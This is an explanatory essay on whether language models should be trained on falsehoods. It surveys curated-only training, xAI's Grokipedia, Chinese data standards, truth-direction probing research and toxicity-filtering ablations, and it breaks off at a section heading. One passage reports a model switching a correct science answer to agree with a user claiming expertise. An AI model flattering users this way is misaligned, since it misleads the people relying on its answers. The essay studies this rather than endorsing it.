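# Should an AI know falsehoods and misinformation it does not believe?

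## What it means to know a falsehood without believing it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Before training one, developers filter the data, using automatic classifiers and some human checking to remove unwanted pages or give them less weight. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions closely match a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions, declines some requests and keeps a steady manner.

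Much of the web is wrong, and pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting the next word of a false sentence and of a true one. A developer concerned about this can use curated-only training, which includes only text that someone has selected or rewritten so that what it asserts is true. Alternatively, the developer can let the model learn about false beliefs, conspiracy theories, propaganda and fiction along with everything else, and try to keep it from believing them.

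That second course assumes that it is possible to know a falsehood without believing it, as people plainly do. A historian of medicine can explain which humour a physician of 1600 would have blamed for a fever, and how much blood that physician would have drawn, and still take paracetamol when ill. Similarly, a language model knows a falsehood without believing it if it can state the claim, recognise it and reason from it on request, but does not rely on it in ordinary answers and actions.

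A model can do four separate things with a false claim. It can represent the claim, meaning that its internal activity encodes the content well enough for the model to finish or paraphrase a sentence that makes the claim. It can recognise the claim as false, and as something that people say. It can assert the claim, stating it as true in its own voice. And it can rely on the claim, letting it affect its reasoning or actions on another matter. Assertion and reliance are easy to confuse, but a model can rely on a claim without asserting it. For example, it might say that a bridge is standing and then plan every delivery route as if the bridge had collapsed. A model that voices a flat-earther in a play neither asserts nor relies on what the character says.

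### Whether a language model can believe anything

Philosophers dispute whether "belief" is the right word for a model's internal states. The more familiar doubt is whether those states represent anything in the world or only track which words tend to follow which. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that the states may represent the world, but point out that representing something is not the same as believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about it. Someone who imagines being head chef of a French restaurant represents a situation, but the imagining isn't defective for being untrue, whereas falsity alone makes a belief defective because truth is its standard of correctness.

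Hofweber and colleagues argue that after pretraining alone, the only standard of correctness for a model's internal states is how well they help predict text. If a simple but wrong picture of the world predicted the training text best, a model that had formed that picture would be working as it should. So a model that has only been pretrained has no beliefs. Post-training can change this, because once human raters reward truthful answers, truthfulness becomes part of what the internal states are for. The same may hold for a model whose developer chose the pretraining text because it was true, though not for one whose text merely happened to be true. This gives a slight philosophical reason to train only on curated text. But Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they take to be true, and a curator can likewise select only what they take to be true.

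They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. Put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities that the model gives to every way of assenting, such as "yes" or "indeed". Call the sum as(*p*). Do the same for every way of dissenting, and call that sum ds(*p*). The strength of belief, or credence, is then

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

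The measure ignores evasive answers, so a model that puts 0.6 on assent, 0.2 on dissent and 0.2 on changing the subject has a credence of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. It captures only the belief that answers reveal, and Hofweber and colleagues note that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. It also covers only what a model asserts, so it would not detect a problem in the model that avoids the bridge.

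A behavioural definition of belief is enough for questions about training data. Under this definition, a model believes a claim to the extent that it asserts the claim in its own voice and relies on it across many kinds of task, including tasks that never mention it. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, and experimenters have implanted false beliefs in models and measured how deep they go. The definition leaves open whether models have beliefs in the fuller, philosophical sense.

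### Kinds of false text

Writers use the usual labels for false text loosely. The senses below are common ones.

| Kind | What makes it that kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The writer believes the claim and has it wrong | A wrong date in a local history |
| Outdated science | The claim fitted the evidence of its day | Continents stay where they are |
| Misinformation | A false claim circulates, whatever the sharers intend | A family passes on a useless home cure |
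| Disinformation | The source knows the claim is false and spreads it to deceive | A forged letter from a minister |
| Conspiracy theory | A secret plot explains public events | The moon landings took place in a studio |
| Propaganda | The text serves a cause, with true or false material | A wartime poster that lists only the enemy's crimes |
| Fiction | Writer and reader both know that nobody vouches for it | A detective novel |

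Several of these kinds are not false by definition. Propaganda can consist entirely of accurate statements, and conspiracy theories occasionally turn out to be right. A rule to remove falsehoods therefore leaves it unclear whether to remove much of what people asking for such a rule have in mind.

The distinction between asserting and reporting a falsehood applies across the whole table and matters more for training. A text asserts a falsehood when it presents the claim as true. It reports a falsehood when it attributes the claim to someone or marks it as false, so the text itself can be entirely accurate. For example, "Some people hold that the Earth is flat" is a true sentence, and an error-free encyclopedia would still have an article on the theory, with its history and its adherents' favourite arguments. Training only on curated text removes asserted falsehoods but can keep reported ones,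 so the model can still learn about false claims.

How much the model keeps in practice depends on the filter. A keyword filter will remove pages that debunk a hoax along with pages that promote it. Even a perfect filter changes what the model learns, because the remaining reports of a false belief tend to be short and written by people who reject it. The model then gets the believers' reasoning, vocabulary and worries second-hand. Fiction is also a problem. A novel's cover shows that it is fiction, but a page from the middle reads like plain assertion.

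### An illustration: chips in vaccines

Suppose a user writes that vaccines contain tracking chips and asks whether to cancel an appointment. The replies below are invented to illustrate the definitions.

A model that had never seen the claim that vaccines contain tracking chips would still know what vaccines contain and how radio chips work. It could well answer that no ingredient is an electronic device, and that nothing small enough to pass through the needle could hold the battery and antenna needed to report a person's location. That is a good answer, but the model would have trouble recognizing what the user was referring to. It might take the question to be about the barcodes and radio tags on medical packaging, and confirm that manufacturers do track their vaccines.

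A model that believed the claim might agree when a user raised it. Or it might have learned in post-training to deny the claim when a user raised it, but still rely on it elsewhere. For example, if a user later asked how to keep their whereabouts private, the model would suggest putting off the booster.

A model that knows the claim is false and that some people believe it would also say no, but unlike the ignorant model, it would be prepared for what the user is likely to say next. It could explain that the rumour spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, that believers often pointed to a remark by Bill Gates about digital certificates of vaccination, and that such a certificate is a database entry and can't be injected. It could also ask what the user had read.

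### Remove it, keep it or mark it

The argument for removing falsehoods from training text is that a model learns to imitate that text, so errors in it become errors in the model's answers, and a developer who tries to correct them afterwards can never be sure of having found them all. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has proposed the most sweeping version of this removal. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports that on 20 June 2025 Musk announced that the next Grok model would rewrite all of human knowledge. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes him describing the purpose as "adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain on the result, because any model that learned from uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage".

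Musk also asked the public for "divisive facts", meaning claims that are politically incorrect but true, and the suggestions included Holocaust denial. This exposes a weakness in the plan, because some person or model has to decide what is true. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter, told Axios that a few companies control these models and that their incentives may differ from their users'. An incident at xAI gives her warning some support. In February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, an employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it.

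An encyclopedia followed the announcement, at least in public. At a conference in September 2025, Musk described how Grok could go through a Wikipedia page, sort its contents into true, partly true, false and missing, and rewrite the page to match. Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presented this as a plan for cleaning training data, while Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*, took it as a description of how Grok answers its users. On 27 October xAI launched Grokipedia, with some 885,000 machine-written articles. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, compared a selection of them with Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia had often copied the text almost entirely. Where it differed, the new material often lacked a source or misled the reader. For example, the entry on the singer Feist had gained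 a sentence about her father's death in May 2021, citing a 2017 list of indie rock songs. Fact-checkers find checking hard too. PolitiFact, which published the comparison, later withdrew one of its criticisms, about the order of the Nobel prizes. A year after the launch, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors, but said the site was good at finding obscure details.

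None of this shows whether a model trained on a rewritten corpus would be better or worse. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI did not disclose Grok 4's training data at launch, so outsiders could not tell whether it included rewritten text. Grokipedia is the closest thing to a public sample of the method, but an encyclopedia is much easier to correct than a forum or a memoir. Grokipedia's errors are stronger evidence against this particular rewriter than against rewriting in general.

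China regulates the truthfulness of training data. A draft from April 2023 would have required data to be "true and accurate", according to a comparison by Tech Jacks Solutions. The final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires only that providers take "effective measures" to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. Seven government departments issued it on 10 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August, according to Gong (2023) in *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures*.

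*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a later national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, set numerical limits and took effect on 1 November 2025. Providers must sample every source, reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter whatever they keep. To comply, at least 96 percent of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 or more items must pass, as must at least 98 percent of a larger machine-checked sample. The standard lists 29 main kinds of illegal and unhealthy content, including "false and harmful information", which is in the same group as incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. Gross inaccuracy as such is in a separate group outside the 29, as a risk for services such as medical information. The filter could therefore remove a true report that embarrasses the state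 and keep a harmless falsehood. Under the standard, the model's output should conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which ties accuracy partly to accepted opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts.

People who oppose filtering out falsehoods worry that accepted opinion may itself be wrong. Stacia Wilson, in Free the People's *A Maximally Truth-Seeking AI Must Include Wrong Information*, imagines an early twentieth-century language model that recommends cigarettes for stress, with the support of doctors, government and the press. A filter that enforces the current consensus preserves its mistakes. Wilson also argues that people will not reconsider a view unless they can see that the AI has weighed their evidence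 fairly, and that strong statements of opposing positions help people understand one another. Wilson adds that unless someone deliberately includes wrong information, a central authority must decide for everyone what is right.

The cigarette example proves slightly less than Wilson wants. A model trained on everything in print in 1930 would have seen a great deal of tobacco advertising and only scattered doubts, and Wilson accepts that current models tend to reproduce the majority view. Even when the training data includes dissent, the model may not give it the right weight.

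John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for knowing opposing views in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. He added that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, because a teacher's summary, with the refutation attached, does not do them justice. Applied to training data, his argument supports including texts that assert falsehoods, rather than relying only on reports of them.

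The remaining position is to keep falsehoods in the training data but control how they are presented and how often they appear. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers might describe a widespread financial scam, with context, but leave out its endless repetition so that the model does not mistake frequency for truth. On sensitive topics, developers might give authoritative sources extra weight. In post-training, they would give the model misleading prompts and reward it for spotting the falsehood. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues consider the raw web unsuitable as it stands because it is not a fair sample of what people think. On social media, posts that question medical science far outperform posts that defend it, and on obscure topics, where little text exists, a hostile group can easily become the leading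 source.

This course would keep most of what Wilson wants a model to know while limiting the exposure that worries Musk. It takes more work than using web text unchanged, since someone has to write or find the context. It also depends on the assumption that a network trained to predict words will learn the label along with the claim.

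## Theory and small models: how a network comes to separate true from false

Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false, yet trained models carry information about truth. As a model processes a sentence, each layer turns the words into a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the sentence is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues did this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) with Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In all the middle and late layers, their probe distinguished true factual statements from altered ones with over 95 percent accuracy. Because the probe was linear, this result means that the two groups of statements separate along a single direction in the space of activations, called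 a truth direction.

The origin of this direction matters when choosing training data. If a network forms it only by training on falsehoods, a corpus without any would leave the model worse at recognising them.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an earlier explanation, based on who wrote the text. No single source is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by following one of them. But sources that are reliable about vaccines tend to be reliable about the climate too, and they often share other features, such as a formal style. The paper calls such a cluster of sources a persona. A model that infers which persona a text comes from can predict the next words better, and it gains a rough way to separate true from false that carries over to new subjects.

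Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A probe could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only the model's activations on the question. They then trained Alpaca on true answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent by an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent by human judges. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not help. On a second set of misconceptions, however, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may therefore reflect habits that suit TruthfulQA, where,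 as they note, the right answer is often "no".

To connect the effect to training data, Joshi and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on equations, each beginning with the name of an invented agent. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one corpus, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was right about a different pair of operators, so no agent was reliable in general. The network was also shown new agents using three of the four operators, and the researchers tested its predictions for how those agents would use the fourth.

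When the corpus included a reliable group, the network predicted true answers from a new agent that had been truthful so far, and false answers from one that had not. Without such a group, its predictions followed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in the training data happened to be wrong about the fourth operator.

Probes could also read both the true and the false answer from the network just before it answered, whichever agent was "speaking". They were at least 92 percent accurate for the true answer and at least 79 percent for the false one, but far less accurate for the answer to an unrelated operation. The network had apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the agent. If large models work similarly, post-training needs to change only which answer the model selects, and the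 false one can stay available for when someone asks about it.

Each equation named its agent, which made the source easy to identify. A language model has to infer the source from the text, and Joshi and colleagues do not know which features it uses or whether they are superficial. A model that relied on formal style to classify text as true would misclassify a well-written forgery.

### A truth bit that saves prediction loss

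Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a truth direction could form without stylistic cues. They built a world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training example is a sequence *x y x′ y′* that makes two claims. For instance, *x* might be "the capital of France", *y* "Paris", *x′* "Churchill's nationality" and *y′* "British".

Each sequence has one hidden bit. With probability ρ the bit is 1, and both attributes are correct. Otherwise it is 0, and both attributes are drawn at random from the full list. The network isn't given the bit, but because the same bit applies to both claims, the first claim is evidence about the second. Ravfogel and colleagues suppose that real text is similar, in that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

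Suppose the network has memorised every correct attribute and has read as far as *x′*. It could ignore the first claim. Its best prediction is then to put probability ρ on the correct attribute and spread the remaining 1 − ρ over the whole list of |A| attributes. For a long list, its average loss in bits is

H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂|A|, where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

H₂ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. Alternatively, the network could compare *y* with the attribute it has stored for *x*. If they match, the sequence is almost certainly true, so the network can put all its probability on the correct attribute and incur no loss. If they differ, the sequence is false, and the best it can do is spread its probability evenly, at a loss of log₂|A|. The average loss is then (1 − ρ) log₂|A|, so inferring the bit saves H₂(ρ).

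With 512 attributes, as in the main experiments, log₂|A| is 9 bits, and the losses are approximately as follows.

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Loss when ignoring the first claim | Loss when checking it | Saving, H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 bits | 4.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 1.37 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.17 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.020 bits | 0.009 bits | 0.011 bits |
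| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking reduces the loss by less as falsehoods become rarer, but at ρ = 0.99 it still removes almost half the loss on that word. Most of the reduction comes from the one sequence in a hundred that is false. On that sequence, the network that checks gives the actual word a hundred times as much probability as the one that doesn't, which lowers the loss by about 6.6 bits.

The calculation depends on falsehoods clustering. If errors occurred independently in the two claims, the first claim would give the network no information about the second, and checking the first would save nothing at any value of ρ.

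### Memorising first, separating later

An incentive doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on these sequences. At ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of examples, and predicted the correct attribute for *x′* even after a false first claim. A probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network stopped predicting the correct attribute after a false claim. It makes sense that memorisation came first, since a network cannot distinguish true claims from false ones before it has learned the relevant facts.

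The trained network does the check by cancellation. It represents each word as a vector, and training makes the vector for a subject roughly opposite to the vector for its correct attribute. Attention, the operation through which a network draws on earlier words, takes an approximate average of the two vectors, which nearly cancel if the pair is correct but leave a large remainder if it is wrong. The network then rescales the result to a standard length. After a correct pair, the vector contains little besides the prediction for *x′*, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and makes it confident. After a wrong pair, the remainder takes up much of that length, so the prediction is weaker. The probe could separate true from false only after this rescaling step.

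When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all of the network's parameters, the truth direction took longer to appear as ρ rose. The central result for curated-only training is that the direction still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but did not appear at ρ = 1, where there were no false sequences.

In a simplified version of the network, the word vectors were fixed, attention always averaged all the words so far, and training adjusted only one matrix. Unlike the fully trained network, this version formed the truth direction even at ρ = 1, and it became less confident after a false claim although its training data contained none. Memorising the facts was apparently enough to produce the cancellation. In the fully trained network, attention learns to ignore the first claim when every sequence is true, because that claim doesn't help predict the second. Ravfogel and colleagues derived this change in attention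 for true sequences, but the derivation doesn't explain why the network keeps attending to the first claim when ρ is just below 1.

This makes the failure at ρ = 1 less worrying for someone who wants to train only on true text. In the toy world, an earlier claim is useful only as evidence of truthfulness. Earlier sentences in ordinary prose also help predict the topic, names and style of later ones, so a language model would have to attend to them even if its corpus contained no falsehoods. It might then form a truth direction, as the simplified network did, but nobody has tested this at scale.

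A real curated corpus would not be at ρ = 1 either, because filters miss some falsehoods, and one false sequence in a thousand was enough for the network in the toy world to separate true from false. A filter might have more effect on how falsehoods cluster. If it removed whole pages of conspiracy theory and left stray errors in otherwise good articles, inferring a truth bit would improve the network's predictions much less. A curated corpus could also keep reported falsehoods. The toy world has none, so its results do not show whether they would have the same effect as asserted ones.

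Here too, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. A direction that forms this way marks agreement with most of the training text, even where that text is wrong.

### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

The theory requires falsehoods to cluster together in the text that models learn from. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had marked whether each event in an article happened. They kept 71,274 event mentions with a "certain" label, from 2,913 articles. Of these mentions, 2.09 percent were labeled "certain-false". If those labels fell at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article both had one would be 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23 percent more between articles than expected by chance.

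These figures are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the label "certain-false" marks events that did not happen according to the article, rather than false statements. In *MAVEN-FACT*, the source of the dataset, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to go solely by the text and ignore what they knew about the world. In one of their examples, a driver braked but was "unable to stop in time". The stopping is labelled certain-false, although the sentence may be accurate. So the figures show that statements about things that didn't happen cluster together, which is compatible with every article being true.

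Most of them probably are, given the choice of articles. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the articles as news, but Li and colleagues labelled an existing collection that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) had assembled in *MAVEN* from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events. About a third of the articles concern military conflicts, and an encyclopedia's account of a failed siege will naturally mention several things that did not happen.

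The labelling procedure may have added some clustering. Li and colleagues told annotators that if an event certainly did not happen, then the events marked as its preconditions did not happen either. Annotators following this rule copy the label from one event to others in the same article.

The hypothesis could still easily be true. A website that promotes one hoax often promotes several, and a careful reference work gets most things right. But testing it would require documents in which each assertion has been checked against the world, which MAVEN-FACT does not provide. Until someone runs such a test, the toy results show what a network would learn if falsehoods clustered, but not how strongly they do.

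### Truth directions in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on simple English sentences, pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. The networks again memorised first and separated true statements from false ones later. Each network learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a direction learned from one type would also separate them for another.

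In Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text, the researchers looked for the behaviour that co-occurrence should produce. They gave the model sentences about which language a person speaks and measured the probability it gave the right answer. That probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model by adding the truth direction to its activations as it processed the text tended to raise the probability, even after false sentences.

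The drop fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that clustered falsehoods in pretraining caused it. A model that is simply good at continuing patterns would also be more likely to give a third wrong answer after two. Either way, the ability to detect that a passage is false also makes a model more likely to continue it with more falsehoods, so a user who opens with false claims may get a worse answer than one who doesn't.

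Checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, show the two phases less distinctly. Between steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of facts that the model completed correctly rose from 24 to 82 percent, and a probe's score for telling true contexts from false ones rose from 0.59 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall then levelled off, but the gap between the model's uncertainty after false contexts and after true ones kept growing for much of the remaining training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling created the separation in Pythia, so large models may develop a truth direction by some other mechanism.

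More recent work has complicated the idea of a single truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with five kinds of true and false statement (definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional). A probe trained on one kind worked well on the other four, even though "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in the fictional set. The shared signal therefore seems closer to "correct by the standard that applies here", and cannot mean "true of the real world". Such a signal is useful for discussing a novel or a conspiracy theory on its own terms, but the model needs something else to recognise that Mordor is invented.

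The same probes from the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, barely above chance, when the model lied to please a user. Ying and colleagues tested them on cases in which the model had answered a science question and then changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on every kind of case together did well, so a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. But steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along narrower directions improved them. This may be why Ravfogel and colleagues succeeded in steering Llama 3 8B, since they used one narrow type of fact. A probe may therefore detect a truth signal that the model does not rely on when answering.

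The signal also depends on how hard a claim is to check. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", a probe was nearly perfect from the fourth of 32 layers. But in layers 4 to 10 the same probe got negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. It classified both kinds correctly only from the middle layers on. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting several cities, the signal emerged in much later layers. Probes generalized less well as the number of steps grew. Telling the model to judge correctness changed the truth direction and could make a probe more general.

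Much misinformation is hard to recognize as false. For example, a misleading claim about vaccine deaths may use real figures but compare them wrongly, so exposing it takes several steps. A model could separate simple facts from simple falsehoods very well and still lack a readily available signal that such a claim is false.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Ravfogel and colleagues made the correct attribute the most frequent one, so their experiments don't show what happens when a corpus gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question equally often, with nothing to indicate which is which. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

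In some corpora, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11. In others, they applied a coherent false rule to every problem of a given type. For example, they might always multiply out *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

The obvious test is to show the network the correct solution and one wrong solution and see which it finds more probable. Krestnikov points out that this test is unfair when errors can take many forms. Suppose a network merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data and gives half its probability to correct solutions. It has to divide the other half among, say, ten possible errors, so the correct solution beats any one of them by ten to one without the network preferring it. Krestnikov therefore adds up every error that the generator could have produced:

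aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)).

A network that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Correct solution preferred to one random error | Aggregate share against random errors | Aggregate share against a coherent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
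| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the network gave correct solutions 59.0 percent of the probability, so it favoured them over random errors, but by much less than the one-against-one test suggests. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, the figure was 59.4 percent. Small networks give some probability to strings that never occurred in training, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a similar test, the smallest network scored only 64 percent even when its corpus contained no errors.

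Networks of every size showed no preference for the truth over the coherent false rules. The scores fell slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings are more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent. Krestnikov also found no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions with every name replaced according to a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo.

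The difference also appeared when the networks wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, a network trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent of test problems, compared with 35.5 percent for one trained on a coherent false rule. The networks were also affected by how often the errors appeared. When solutions that followed the false rule made up 60 percent of the corpus, the smallest network preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. When they made up 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent of pairs. Random errors had less effect. With four of them for every correct solution, the largest network still gave the correct solution a probability of 36 percent, whereas copying the frequencies would give it 20 percent.

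One coherent rule was an exception. It added a constant to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. With this rule, the correct solution got 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation. A single wrong step may be harder to sustain when the steps around it follow the true rules, but this is a guess.

### Predictability, not compression

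Krestnikov originally explained the preference for truth by compression. Training a network to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text. The correct rules and a coherent false rule are both compact, but random errors require the network to store a separate answer for each problem. If compression caused the preference for truth, that preference should be stronger when the false system is more complicated.

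The experiments did not support the paper's claim about compression, and Krestnikov has withdrawn it. The main evidence in the first version was that replacing one false rule with two raised one-against-one accuracy from 47 to 79 percent. But the aggregate share for the same networks went from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The network had divided the probability it gave to false answers between two of them, so the true answer beat each one more often. In another experiment, Krestnikov varied the number of constants a false rule had to store from 1 to 64, and the aggregate share at 86 million parameters did not rise. Compression remains only in the paper's title and as the motivation for the design.

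The share of correct solutions did depend on whether the network could predict the error. In these experiments, the wrong answer differed from the right one by some offset. When the offset was random, a network with 474 million parameters gave the correct solution 54.9 percent of the time. When the offset depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the network can learn, the share fell to 43.4 percent. When it depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49 percent. The contrast between random and learnable offsets held for networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

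The drop below 50 percent may mean only that the networks were less sure of their arithmetic, not that they came to prefer the learnable falsehood. The correct answer still held 65 percent against the particular wrong answer that fit the pattern. Krestnikov's saved results can't distinguish the two explanations.

### From false algebra to conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory resembles a coherent rule in that its claims are consistent. People who think the moon landings were staged repeat one another and give the same answer to many different questions, whereas honest mistakes about the landings vary, with one writer getting the date wrong and another the name of the module. Propaganda is often consistent by design, since a campaign works by getting many outlets to tell one story. If Krestnikov's results carried over, ordinary pretraining would slightly reduce the effect of scattered mistakes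 but not of an organised falsehood. Where repetitions of the falsehood outnumbered corrections, as they can on obscure topics, the model would favour the falsehood. A developer with a limited budget for filtering or labelling should then spend it on coordinated falsehoods before typing errors and wrong dates.

It is uncertain, however, whether results from arithmetic carry over to such text. A false rule for multiplying out brackets conflicts with very little else in a corpus of algebra problems. The claim that the moon landings were staged conflicts with published work on lunar rock, with the records of observatories that tracked the flights, and with the behaviour of the Soviet Union, which had a strong motive to expose a fake. One of Krestnikov's side experiments suggests that such conflicts could matter. When the problems with coherent errors included verification steps from other areas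 of mathematics, the smallest network preferred the correct solution in 71 percent of pairs, up from 47. But Krestnikov measured this only with the one-against-one test, which had already given him misleading results about compression.

Conspiracy theories are also less consistent than algebra. Rival versions contradict each other, and believers change the story to answer objections, so it may be harder for a network to predict what the theory implies for a new question. Krestnikov's evidence suggests that this should make the network less likely to favor the theory. His networks were also small, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

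The largest difference is that real text has context. Krestnikov's networks were trained on problems followed by either a right or a wrong solution, with nothing to indicate which would follow. In Joshi and colleagues' equations the agent's name indicated this, and in Ravfogel and colleagues' sequences the first claim did. Web pages have many such cues, including the site's name, its vocabulary, its tone and the other claims on the page. With these cues, a network can learn both the true and the false system and keep them separate. Coherence might even help, because a consistent body of false claims is easier to recognise as a single system than a collection of unrelated errors.

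A model that keeps the two systems apart could still assert either one. In the toy world, it asserted the one with more examples in the training data, and later training on a few hundred true answers shifted Alpaca toward the true one. But both results depend on the model being able to tell the systems apart. A forum post about lizard people contains many cues that help it do so, but there are very few in propaganda that copies a news agency's layout and prose and surrounds its one false claim with accurate reporting.

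## Training runs with harmful text removed or added

Toy networks show how falsehoods in a corpus can shape a model. Filtering ablations, in which researchers train otherwise similar models with and without one kind of text, are closer to the choice a developer faces. The main ablations so far have removed or added toxic text (insults, threats, slurs and obscenity) or dangerous technical knowledge. The results apply to falsehood only by analogy, because toxicity and falsehood don't always occur together.

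### The cost of removing toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of filtering out toxic text, which many developers were already doing. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored documents for toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and tried five cut-offs from lenient to strict. They then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same tasks, so systematic differences in the results had to come from pretraining.

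Stricter filters made the models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. Question-answering scores also fell in most subjects, including those unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter kept 61 percent of the training corpus, C4, and lowered the average score by 2.7 percent. Removing the least toxic 8 percent of the corpus instead raised the average by 1.7 percent. A model trained without the least toxic text did best on every test of identifying toxicity.

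Longpre and colleagues caution that the losses may simply come from having less training text. That probably doesn't explain all of them, because a quality filter that kept only 46 percent of C4 raised the average slightly. Another reason may be that toxic documents often scored well on quality. Books in particular combine careful prose with swearing and sex, so a filter for offensive language removes some of the best writing.

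They advised favouring the ability to identify toxicity during pretraining and curbing toxic output afterwards. They did not test whether the later correction works better on a model that has read more toxic text.

### Adding text from 4chan

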